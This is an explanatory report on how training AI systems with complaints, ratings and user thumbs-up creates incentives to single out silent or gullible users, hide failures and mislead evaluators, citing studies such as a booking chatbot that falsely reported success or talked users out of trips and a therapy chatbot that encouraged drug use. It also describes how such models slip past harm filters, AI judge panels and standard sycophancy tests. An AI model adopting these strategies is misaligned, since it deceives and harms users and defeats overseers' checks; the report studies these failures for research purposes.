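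City services may work in a similar way. *Where the Sidewalk Ends* (De Benedictis-Kessner, 2023) compared the condition of a large city's sidewalks with residents' use of its 311 service-request line. Sidewalk quality differed along racial and socioeconomic lines, and the study's subtitle names participation as a contributor to the inequity. A city that sends repair crews where residents request them could produce such a gap without singling out any group.

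For a commercial system, though, B may be positive even if the company never puts refunds into the reward. Any part of the reward that favors doing less for the customer has the same effect, such as a bonus for short conversations or a penalty for handing the customer to a human. A reward for resolved conversations does too, if a conversation counts as resolved when the customer gives up and leaves. Determining whether a system has an incentive to target silent users would therefore require knowing the whole reward, including the terms unrelated to complaints.

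### Preventing the complaint

In the model so far, c is a fixed trait of the user, but the system can lower c and so earn reward for treating even vocal users badly. Suppose it refuses a vocal customer a refund by citing an invented policy that excludes opened packages. If this lowers the chance of a complaint from 0.5 to 0.1, the refusal adds 0.5 to the reward, whereas a plain refusal would have subtracted 1.5.

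The system can do this by lowering any factor of c. Hiding an error makes the user less likely to notice it. Inventing a policy makes the user less likely to blame the system, and requiring many extra steps makes them less likely to go through with a complaint. The system could also send the user to a channel whose complaints never reach the training data.

Preventing complaints can raise the reward even when B is zero. Once something has gone wrong, an honest admission leads to a complaint with probability c₀ and a cover-up leads to one with probability c₁, so covering up raises the expected reward by (c₀ − c₁)L. A reward based only on complaints therefore gives the system a reason to hide problems, though not to cause them. The gain is largest with the users most likely to complain, so this kind of deception may fall mainly on them.

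In the ticket-booking simulation by Williams and colleagues, training taught a model to avoid telling users that a booking had failed. The model gained nothing from the failed booking itself, but simulated users tended to give negative feedback when it told them about the error. It avoided telling them mainly by saying that the booking had succeeded, carrying on as if it had never tried to book (for example, by asking for more information), or trying to talk the user out of the trip. In one example, it asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

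The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the first model from learning to claim falsely that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead. That is arguably worse for anyone monitoring the system, because a traveler with no ticket will eventually discover the lie, while someone who decided not to travel may never learn that a booking had failed. The users were language models, so the experiment shows that a model can learn this strategy in training, but not how often it would work on people.

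Companies can also discourage complaints by making them tiresome. *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* analyzes customer service in which the first agent can offer only limited compensation and a customer who wants more must take the claim to a manager. It finds that a company can make more money this way, because the extra hassle deters customers with less serious claims and some with illegitimate ones. *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019), an account of this research for general readers, describes a call center whose agents could offer only a replacement or information about the order. They told anyone who insisted on a refund to call the US headquarters during business hours. The article adds that women, African Americans and Latinos may face more hassle when they complain, and that customers who face more hassle are less likely to pursue a claim.

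A company can do this without predicting who will stay silent, because customers' responses show who will object. The refund system could refuse all 1,000 customers at first and then pay anyone who objects. On average, 452 customers would object and receive their money. The other 548 would get nothing, including half of the vocal customers and 98% of the silent ones. If the system loses no reward when an objection ends in payment, this approach adds 548 to its reward, about six times as much as refusing only the silent customers. The approach stops increasing the reward once each such objection reduces it by more than about 1.2. Comparing the system's first replies would reveal no difference in treatment, since every customer gets the same refusal.

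### Officials who give in to avoid complaints

Complaints can also make a decision-maker too generous. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) analyzes officials who decide whether people get something they want, such as a benefit, a medical procedure or a green card. Applicants know whether they qualify, but officials may misjudge this. Supervisors rely on complaints to find officials' mistakes, but an applicant who is wrongly approved has no reason to complain.

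Suppose the official's judgment is correct with probability q, and the official thinks that an applicant should not get the benefit. If the official refuses, there is a probability of 1 − q that this is a mistake. The applicant then complains, and the supervisor investigates with probability r_c. If the official approves the application anyway, the approval is a mistake with probability q. Nobody complains about it, so the official gets caught only if the supervisor happens to check, which has probability r_n. The penalty for a mistake is the same either way, so the official has no incentive to give in only if

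(1 − q) × r_c ≤ q × r_n

Suppose an official is right 80% of the time, and a supervisor investigates every complaint and checks 10% of approvals. When the official thinks an application should fail, refusing it carries a 20% risk of a penalty and approving it carries an 8% risk. The official will therefore approve it, even though it probably should fail. To remove this incentive, the supervisor would have to check at least 25% of approvals or investigate fewer complaints.

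Prendergast finds that the best solution is to ignore some complaints and check more approvals. In one version of the model, the cost of investigating rises with the square of its probability. A supervisor who ignored the official's incentives would investigate every complaint and check 20% of approvals. To keep the official both careful and honest, the supervisor does best by investigating about 95% of complaints and checking about 24% of approvals. The supervisor should ignore more of the valid complaints when officials are less competent, because an official who is often wrong has more to fear from refusing people. In the same version of the model, the share ignored reaches about 30% for officials who are right only slightly more than half the time.

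Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective* reports how Prendergast applied this idea to the Los Angeles police. Until the mid-1990s the department investigated 50% to 70% of complaints against officers, and from 1998 it investigated all of them. It fired an average of 13 officers a year for wrongdoing between 1992 and 1997, and 55 in 1998. Narcotics arrests fell by half between 1998 and 2001. Prendergast attributes this to officers starting to "drive and wave", passing through poor neighborhoods without stopping anyone, because they were unlikely to face a complaint for not making an arrest.

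This fits the model, but it is a before-and-after comparison in one city. A police scandal and an easier complaints procedure came in the same period, so the new policy on investigations may not explain the whole change. Some of the caution may also have been welcome, since shootings involving officers fell by 45% in 1998.

Prendergast (2002), in *Consumers and Agency Problems*, finds that feedback from consumers improves decisions when they want what the organization wants, but can make decisions worse when the two sides disagree. A customer-service system faces both situations. The company and the customer both want a lost parcel found, but only the customer wants a refund for a parcel that arrived safely.

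### Bias by error and bias by person

In Prendergast's model, whether someone complains depends on the kind of error, and everyone an official wrongly refuses is equally willing to complain. In the refund example, whether someone complains also depends on the person.

| Chance of a complaint | Vocal customer | Silent customer |
|---|---|---|
| System wrongly refuses a refund | 50% | 2% |
| System wrongly pays a refund | 0% | 0% |

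The first kind of bias makes the system too generous, and the second makes it too harsh toward silent customers. Both can occur in the same system. Suppose vocal customers whose claims are invalid complain 30% of the time when the system turns them down. Refusing them changes the reward by 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.5, so the system learns to pay them. It also learns to refuse silent customers with valid claims. Refunds then go to the people who complain, whether or not they deserve them. (Prendergast's model has no groundless complaints, because investigations always uncover the truth and so there is nothing to gain from one. A reward that subtracts points for every complaint, justified or not, has no such safeguard.)

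Slough (2022), in *Squeaky Wheels and Inequality in Bureaucratic Service Provision*, adapts the theory of complaint-based oversight to people who differ in how hard they find it to complain. An official chooses how much effort to put into serving a citizen, and a citizen who doesn't get the service can complain to a politician, who may then correct the failure and penalize the official. Effort is costly, so the official gains by doing less, as the refund system gains by refusing. If the official and the politician have no favorites, a citizen who would complain gets more effort than one who wouldn't, by an amount equal to

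1 / (c_B × c_P)

Here c_B is the cost of the official's effort and c_P is the cost of the politician's checks. If c_B is 1 and c_P is 4, the prospect of a complaint raises the chance of receiving the service by 25 percentage points. As c_P rises, complaints lead to fewer checks and the gap shrinks.

To test this, Slough had actresses telephone local government offices across Colombia with questions about two anti-poverty programs. Each actress played both lower-class and lower-middle-class callers, using different vocabulary and forms of address. Of 1,836 planned calls, 1,194 were answered. Lower-class callers received some useful information in 50% of answered calls. In comparisons of calls to the same office, lower-middle-class callers were 8.1 percentage points more likely to receive it. Officials were also more likely to tell lower-class callers to come to the office without saying which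 documents to bring.

Slough answers the objection that officials might just have preferred better-off callers by pointing out that the gap appeared where the theory predicts that complaints matter most. The gap was clear for SISBÉN, where politicians had intervened more, and not detectable for the other program, although the difference between the two programs was not statistically significant. It also appeared in poorer municipalities but not in the least poor ones. A lower-middle-class person ranks higher among their neighbors in a poor town, and so presumably finds it easier to complain there.

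The experiment gives strong evidence that officials treated callers differently by class, and weaker evidence that fear of complaints was the reason. None of the callers complained, and Slough had to use local poverty and survey data on who joins protests to infer how easily they could have. Slough describes the officials as neglecting marginalized citizens. In the terms this report uses for AI systems, their behavior is closer to targeting, since they gave less help to people whose way of speaking marked them as lower-class.

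Some remedies for one bias make the other worse. Ignoring some complaints, as Prendergast recommends within limits, makes officials less afraid to refuse people who don't qualify. In the refund example, doing so lowers the average penalty per complaint. If the company ignored two-thirds of complaints at random, the threshold would rise from 0.2 to 0.6, and the system would refuse vocal customers as well.

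To protect the silent customers, the penalty for a complaint would have to be more than 50 times the gain from a refusal. But the system would then pay any customer with more than a 2% chance of complaining, however weak their claim. No penalty would protect customers who never notice that the system has wronged them, because their chance of complaining, c, is zero. Checking cases without complaints, the other half of Prendergast's remedy, can expose both wrongful refusals and wrongful payments.

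Slough recommends making it easier to complain, especially for people who now find it hard. Ending complaint-based oversight would also remove the bias it causes, but officials would make less effort for everyone. In the refund example, making it easier to complain would change the system's behavior only if the silent customers became more than 20% likely to complain. If that likelihood rose from 2% to 15%, the system would still refuse all 100 of them, but the company would receive about 15 complaints instead of two.

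## Evaluators who differ in what they notice

Making it easier to complain doesn't help people who never notice that something went wrong. Paid evaluators in standard RLHF don't have to decide whether to speak up, but they too have to notice errors, and the detection probability, d, varies from person to person.

Suppose evaluators rate answers, and those who notice a certain error subtract P points while the others subtract nothing. On average the error costs the model

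P × d̄

where d̄ is the mean of the evaluators' detection probabilities. Take an answer about combining two medicines that contains a dangerous mistake. One evaluator in ten is a pharmacist, who would notice it 90% of the time, and the others would notice it 5% of the time. Then d̄ is 0.135. A clumsy sentence that everyone notices costs the model more on average, even if evaluators take off only a fifth as many points for it.

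When evaluators compare answers instead of rating them, training can even encourage the mistake. Suppose they compare the wrong answer with a correct one, and those who notice the mistake choose the correct answer. The others prefer the wrong answer 60% of the time, because a confident false statement reads better than a careful caveat. The correct answer then wins with probability

d̄ + 0.4 × (1 − d̄)

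This is below one half whenever d̄ is below 1/6. With a d̄ of 0.135, the correct answer wins only 48% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score the wrong answer higher. If three evaluators in ten were pharmacists, d̄ would be 0.305 and the correct answer would win 58% of comparisons. The reward model would then learn to score the correct answer higher, which would also protect people who aren't pharmacists.

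Made-up references are a likely example of such a mistake, since a reader who doesn't look them up may trust the answer more. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that only checking reveals whether an answer is sourced or just looks sourced, and that companies collecting preferences skip this expensive step.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Sometimes d is low because the evaluator cannot see the error. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyzed RLHF in which the model has full information and the evaluator sees only part of what happened. They give the example of ChatGPT users, who could rate an answer without seeing the web pages the chatbot had read to produce it.

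In their model, the evaluator sees some observations, such as a log file, and forms a belief about the events behind them. The evaluator then tends to prefer whichever log suggests the better outcome. Ordinary RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it trains the model to maximize how good the events look, G_obs, instead of how good they are, G. The difference between the two can go either way:

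- overestimation error: E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)
- underestimation error: E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the trained model with the best possible one. In *deceptive inflation*, the trained model looks better than the best one and has a higher average overestimation error. In *overjustification*, the trained model has a lower average underestimation error than the best one but actually performs worse, because it puts too much effort into showing its work. They compare this to a PhD student who uses a whole hour-long meeting to go through last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

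They prove that if RLHF prefers a worse model to the best one, the preferred model must show at least one of these failures. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. On average, how good a model looks equals how good it is, plus E⁺, minus E⁻, so a worse model can look better than the best one only if its E⁺ is higher or its E⁻ is lower.

In one example, an AI agent is supposed to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package. It can skip CUDA, install it normally, or install it with a command that hides any error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator thinks there is a probability p that the agent hid a failed installation and a probability 1 − p that it never tried to install CUDA.

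Suppose, for illustration, that a successful installation is worth 10, skipping it 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −8, and that installation succeeds half the time. Installing normally is worth 2.5 on average, and the evaluator values it correctly. Hiding errors is worth only 1 on average, but the evaluator values it at 5 − 4p, so it looks better than installing normally whenever p is below 0.625. When Lang and colleagues trained an agent on a simulated evaluator, the agent switched from hiding errors to installing openly at exactly the point their own version of this calculation predicted.

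Their analysis has a single evaluator, but it extends easily to several who differ in how suspicious they are. If the company averages their ratings, only the mean of p matters. When one evaluator in ten has a p of 0.9 and the others have 0.1, the mean is 0.18, and the agent learns to hide errors from all of them.

Suspicious evaluators can also cause problems. In a second example, the agent installs NumPy, another software package, and a successful installation shows no message by default. If evaluators suspect that silence means the agent skipped the installation, the agent learns to produce a long log that nobody wants to read. Users who would have trusted the agent get the log too.

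Developers who knew what evaluators believed could correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed to find the best behavior. The correction found it in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In practice, beliefs differ between people and nobody has a list of them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) acknowledges that developers can't realistically model beliefs precisely, and instead looks for belief models flexible enough to include the true one.

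### An experiment with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of how RLHF changes what people notice. In the first of two tasks, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but it was usually far too long to read in that time. In the second task, a model wrote Python programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether each one was correct. They could run the programs and write their own tests.

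The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. They judged answers from each model before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which. For the question task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. For programming, the reward depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few easy tests.

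| Setup | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong answers they accepted, before and after | Evaluators whose error rate rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 71% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 76% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 90% |

After RLHF, evaluators approved of the models' answers more often, though the answers were barely more accurate. In the first setup, the evaluators ended up judging answers less accurately than random guessing would, and their d for wrong answers fell from 59% to 35%. So d depends on the model as well as the evaluator.

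After RLHF, the models were better at arguing for wrong answers, for example by inventing statistics that sounded relevant. Their programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluator wrote, but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, yet often failed the evaluator's first test. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF, so lack of effort doesn't explain the results.

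Wen and colleagues calculated the shares in the last column to check whether a few gullible people had produced the result. Most evaluators got worse, which suggests that the models had learned to exploit weaknesses that many people share.

The shares are much weaker evidence of how evaluators differ. Someone whose error rate didn't rise might have a skill that the others lacked, or might have received easier questions the second time, since nobody judged the same question twice. All the evaluators had relevant experience, and Wen and colleagues list the lack of more and less capable evaluators as a limitation. The study didn't test whether less skilled people would miss more, though that is plausible.

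### Problems with the experiment

The question task has a bigger problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it had cut the passages so short during training that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models never saw the passages. Training therefore couldn't teach the model to answer correctly, though it could still make its answers sound correct.

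Chandna and colleagues corrected these problems in the setup with the general reward model and switched to a newer language model that could read whole passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it still didn't fall as the reward rose, so the original result seems to have depended on other details of the setup too.

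They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two setups. So the evaluators' error rates still show how badly those models misled people, but they are poor evidence that a well-run RLHF process produces such models. The programming result looks somewhat stronger, because the code had cut short only about a third of the problems.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the missing information as realistic, because evaluators with limited time can't check long texts. This is partly right, since plenty of people ask a chatbot about a contract because they don't want to read it. But a reward model that isn't given the passage can hardly detect wrong answers, while the human evaluators detected more than half of them before RLHF.

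The corrected run suggests that when the reward distinguishes right from wrong well enough, being right can be the easiest way to earn it. How accurate the reward must be will depend on the task. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on training with imperfect judges, describes experiments in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left a model worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. It also finds that a judge's systematic errors do much less damage, and act much like random noise, when the model can't exploit them to earn reward.

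### What a model knows about its judge

A model usually has no information about the paid evaluator who will judge its answer. Someone else usually wrote the prompt, and the standard reward model that Liu and colleagues describe has no term for the evaluator.

A user who gives feedback has usually also written the prompt. Someone who asks whether a drug inhibits a particular liver enzyme is more likely to catch a pharmacological mistake than someone who asks about "the little white pills". The user's earlier conversations may be even more informative. The relevant number is the mean d among users who write like this one, which can be far from the mean d among all users.

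In the medicine example, training favors the wrong answer when d̄ is below 1/6. If the model can tell pharmacists from other people, the result is quite different:

| | 10% of judges are pharmacists | 30% of judges are pharmacists |
|---|---|---|
| Model can't tell who will judge | Everyone gets the wrong answer | Everyone gets the correct answer |
| Model can tell who will judge | Only pharmacists get the correct answer | Only pharmacists get the correct answer |

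Hiring more experts therefore helps everyone if the model has no information about who will judge its answer. If it has that information, the experts protect only themselves and people who write like them.

Chandna and colleagues also stress the difference between paid evaluators and users. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and write that this has happened in real products because of feedback from users rather than paid evaluators. Carroll, one of Chandna's two coauthors, also worked on the study by Williams and colleagues.

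Chatbot Arena is an intermediate case. Its judges are anonymous but write their own prompts, so a reward model trained on their choices could in principle learn to associate certain kinds of prompt with less demanding judges.

Even when evaluators are anonymous, it matters whom the company hires. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites figures OpenAI published in 2022, which show that roughly half of its evaluators were Filipino or Bangladeshi and roughly half were aged 25 to 34. Such a group would presumably spot a mistake about buses in Manila more easily than one about American pensions. A user in Ohio who is about to retire depends on someone noticing the pension mistake.

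### Would more evaluators help?

Hiring more people from the same pool makes the average rating more precise but doesn't change d̄. Ten thousand such evaluators would still notice the medicine mistake only 13.5% of the time on average. More evaluators would help if the company rejected an answer whenever anyone objected, though this would also cause more false alarms. With ten evaluators, the chance that at least one notices the mistake is 1 − (1 − 0.135)¹⁰, or about 77%. This calculation assumes that the evaluators notice things independently, so it fails if they share a blind spot.

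AI models now do much of this judging, and their errors are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct label was the majority verdict of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one. The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time.

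Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much averaging helps. If J judges make errors of the same typical size, and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the panel's average error, as a fraction of a single judge's, is

1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J

If judges' errors were independent, nine judges would reduce the variance to 11% of a single judge's. At the average correlation Kohli measured, 0.391, they reduce it only to 46%, about as much as two independent judges would. No number of judges could reduce it below 39%.

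Training makes this problem worse because the model can learn the errors that all the judges share. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small model on its own verdicts about its answers to school math problems, while suppressing its step-by-step reasoning to keep it inaccurate. The model went from accepting 72% of its answers to accepting 94%, but its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers. A panel of judges from three families accepted an answer only if no judge objected. It still accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. This was the mildest of three runs, which averaged 65% after training.

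The share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell from 71.9% to 1.2% when it had to work out and commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging. Merely telling it to recompute the answer had no such effect. A human evaluator who works out the answer first might benefit in the same way, although Zhou tested only AI judges. The problem is also smaller for models that make few mistakes. When the model could reason step by step, it was right about 84% of the time before training, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and the model's accuracy was only about 9 percentage points.

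In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) used the average score from four AI evaluators to reward a model and saw a similar failure. The model's accuracy on math problems rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising, because the model had found formulaic arguments that most of the evaluators approved. In a version with a single evaluator, showing the evaluator the correct answer in 1% of cases largely prevented this.

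That small amount of outside information is valuable because disagreement within a panel reveals only the errors that its judges don't share. Afrin and Shihab prove that if every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, their scores look exactly as they would if the answer were that much better. Even so, when Afrin and Shihab used judges to choose among 32 answers to each math problem, panels of five chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did.

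### Would more consistent evaluators help?

A company could also drop its least reliable evaluators. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked at how consistently people rate similar content. One annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harmfulness of two requests for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0, though the requests differed mainly in wording.

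In PluriHarms, a dataset of such harm ratings, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If a company used such labels to train a safety system, its choice of annotators would change what the system learned to refuse.

Lapses in noticing could explain this pattern. An annotator who recognizes a danger in one wording and misses it in another will give inconsistent ratings, and the misses will lower their average. But the pattern could also come from annotators who rate nearly everything 95, since they will look very consistent and have a high average whether or not they read the prompts carefully. The 18.6% is therefore evidence that the choice of annotators matters a great deal, but not that the consistent ones are right. Ghafouri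 and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would improve a reward model.

Companies probably can't find consistent annotators by recruiting for demographic, ideological or psychological traits, which explained little or none of the variation in consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving annotators a few repeated items instead. This would identify people who sometimes miss a danger, but not those who always miss it, since their answers would be consistent.

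## An experiment in which models learned to single out users

A model that can tell something about the person judging its answers could learn to treat people differently. In a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, Williams and colleagues tested whether training on user feedback teaches a model to do this. They built four settings, including the booking simulation in which a chatbot learned to hide failed bookings.

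| Setting | What the simulated user does | What training taught the model |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Describes a problem such as gambling, drinking or theft | To encourage the harmful behavior |
| Booking | Asks for a ticket, but the booking tool always fails | To hide the failure or discourage the booking |
| Advice | Asks whether to try something risky, such as smoking | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
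| Politics | Asks a question that hints at their political views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

### Training on simulated thumbs

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 openings for the conversations, and a second language model played the users. This second model also predicted how the user would rate the chatbot's answers from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues wanted the ratings to work like thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which users press only occasionally, so they labelled the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. In a round of 160 conversations, that leaves ten of each.

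They trained the chatbot on these labels with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes answers with a thumbs-up more likely and answers with a thumbs-down less likely. Unlike standard RLHF, KTO doesn't need two answers to the same prompt. The updated chatbot then held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising. The main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and they used GPT-4o-mini to rate how harmful its answers were.

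At first, every simulated user was gameable, and harmful behavior grew in all four settings. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and explained how to keep anyone from noticing.

### When few users reward harm

Real users of a therapy chatbot wouldn't all want encouragement to gamble, so Williams and colleagues mixed gameable users with others who rewarded good advice. They gave the chatbot notes on each user's age, job, history and character traits, supposedly from earlier conversations. The notes suggested that gameable users were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions.

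The two groups also rated answers differently. In conversations about overspending, for example, the model playing a gameable user was told that the user wanted the chatbot to approve of the spending, while the model playing any other user was told that the user wanted the chatbot to tell them not to overspend. The same harmful answer therefore earned high ratings from gameable users and low ratings from the others, so the chatbot could get the most reward only by telling the two groups apart.

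Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. It gave gameable users harmful answers almost as often as when they made up a much larger share of users. Another version, trained with 10% gameable users, advised a restaurant owner who had gone three days without methamphetamine and was struggling to stay awake at work. When the notes included the traits of a gameable user, the chatbot told him to take a small hit. When the researchers changed only those traits, it suggested exercise or meditation.

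In a post about the experiment, Williams and colleagues argue that so few users could have such an effect because the number of examples probably matters more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about Paris. If this argument is right, a company with millions of users could have enough examples even if far fewer than 2% of those users were gameable.

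How the experiment selected conversations may also have helped. Only an eighth of them were used for training. If conversations with both groups were selected from a single pool, and every conversation with a gameable user received an extreme rating, 2% of users would have supplied 16% of the training data. Silent users, by contrast, supply a smaller share of the feedback than their share of the user population.

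### Less obvious clues

An obvious objection is that notes calling someone gullible practically tell the chatbot whom to exploit. Williams and colleagues checked this in four further versions of the therapy setting, each with equal numbers of gameable and other users:

- **Clear wording.** Without any notes, the chatbot could tell the groups apart fairly easily from their messages. It learned the harmful behavior faster than with the notes.
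- **Subtle wording.** The messages gave much weaker clues. The chatbot struggled to distinguish the groups from one message but managed it when the conversation continued.
- **Identical openings.** The chatbot had to rely on what users wrote later. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.
- **Favorite color.** The notes returned, but the groups differed only in whether they liked red or blue. The chatbot again learned faster than when the notes described gullibility.

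Williams and colleagues suggest that calling a user gullible may have made the chatbot more careful, and so less likely to try the harmful answers that training could reinforce. In any case, the color version shows that the clue can be unrelated to vulnerability, as long as it correlates with a different pattern of ratings.

These checks address the objection about the word "gullible", but none of them combined weak clues with a small group of gameable users. If a harmful answer gains as much reward with a gameable user as it loses with anyone else, giving it to users who show a clue increases average reward only when more than half of those users are gameable. Any clue that is more common among gameable users is enough when the two groups are equal in size, but if only 2% of users are gameable, the clue must be more than 49 times as common among them as among everyone else.

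The version with identical openings falls far short of that. If the chatbot kept the same error rates in a population of 1,000 with 20 gameable users, it would behave harmfully with 15 of them and 196 of the others. Only about 7% of those 211 users would reward it, so training would discourage the behavior unless the chatbot found a better clue. Williams and colleagues also expected the rates to depend on the mix of users. The result at 2% is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to single out a small group with a clear mark, but it doesn't show how often real users carry such a mark.

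### Safety data and filters

The researchers then tried to prevent the harmful behavior while still training on user feedback. They mixed in examples from two public datasets of people's judgments about safe and helpful answers, but this didn't help much, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. The likely reason is that a model can do well on both kinds of data by answering safely in general and harmfully when it sees signs that a user is gameable.

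The other approach was to have GPT-4o-mini examine the conversations before training. Williams and colleagues tried four kinds of filter:

| Filter | What it did |
|---|---|
| General question | Removed conversations in which GPT-4o-mini judged the chatbot's behavior harmful |
| List of principles | Did the same, but judged the behavior against a detailed list of principles |
| Harm score | Scored harm from 1 to 5 and removed anything above 2 |
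| Negative examples | Used the harmful conversations as examples of what to avoid, instead of removing them |

Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and none solved the problem in every setting. In the therapy and politics settings, the filters recognized most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful. Among the milder answers that passed the filter, the more encouraging ones received better ratings, so the chatbot's answers became even more encouraging. Eventually the filter rejected almost all of its therapy conversations. In those two settings, using the filter to block answers before users see them would work better than using it only to clean the training data.

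Filtering failed in the booking setting for a different reason. The filter had access to the booking tool's error, and its instructions gave hiding an error as an example of deception, so it stopped the lies about successful bookings. But discouraging the trip still earned better ratings than admitting the error, and the model could discourage the trip without making a false statement for the filter to catch, for example by asking about the weather in New York.

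A filter on a refund system could have the same problem. It might catch an invented refund policy but miss a reply with the question "Is a $40 claim really worth the trouble?"

The booking setting did make it unusually easy for the chatbot to discover that it could hide errors. Its instructions said that users couldn't see error messages and wouldn't know about an error unless the chatbot mentioned it, which amounted to saying that d was close to zero. A deployed model might have to learn this from its training, or might find similar information in its instructions.

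### What the standard tests missed

Williams and colleagues checked whether a company that trained such a chatbot by accident would discover the problem with its usual tests. They used one test of toxic language and two of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The first sycophancy test checks whether the model's answers to quiz questions change when the user suggests an answer. The second checks whether its feedback on a poem, argument or math solution becomes more flattering when the user claims to like the work.

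Even chatbots trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as before training. The therapy chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently than before. Adding safety data improved the therapy chatbot's test scores but didn't make it less harmful to gameable users.

Nothing in the test questions marked the person asking as gameable, so the chatbot answered as it would answer anyone else. When a reader asked about adding such marks, one of the researchers guessed that the scores would get much worse. The researcher also thought companies could afford to run tests with each user's stored notes, though these tests would probably miss some of the harmful behavior.

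Reading the chatbot's reasoning wouldn't necessarily help either. When the researchers asked the therapy chatbot to write out its reasoning first, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one extreme case, the notes said that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user. The chatbot still recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts, usually insisting that the doctors were wrong. A reviewer looking for openly malicious reasoning would have missed most of these cases.

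The behavior also spread to settings not used in training. A chatbot trained only in the advice setting consistently lied about failed bookings. Complaints about one service may therefore reveal little about where else a model has started to misbehave.

### Would real people reward harmful answers?

The simulated users are the experiment's most obvious weakness. Llama-3-8B-Instruct played most of them, following short instructions about what they wanted. Some of the settings are also strange, since the booking tool never works and advice users who go through with the risky action always enjoy it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this but say they wanted to show that the behavior can emerge, not how often it would. For it to emerge, only a small minority of real users need to reward harmful answers, perhaps because they want approval or because the damage comes later.

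They considered an experiment with real users too costly and possibly unethical, and cited the study by Wen and colleagues as evidence from real people. That evidence is weaker now that Chandna and colleagues have found the problems with the study's question task. But there is now better evidence that people sometimes approve of answers that may harm them.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or moral judgments, or lead the user to act against their own values. For example, a user might have the chatbot write every message in their romantic relationship. Among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some people later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and a thumbs-up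 given before then wouldn't reflect that regret.

In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. That is less than the 2% in the experiment, and vulnerable users aren't necessarily gameable. The study is also observational, so it doesn't show that training on thumbs-ups caused Claude's behavior. The thumbs-up rates include only people who pressed a button, so we don't know what the others thought.

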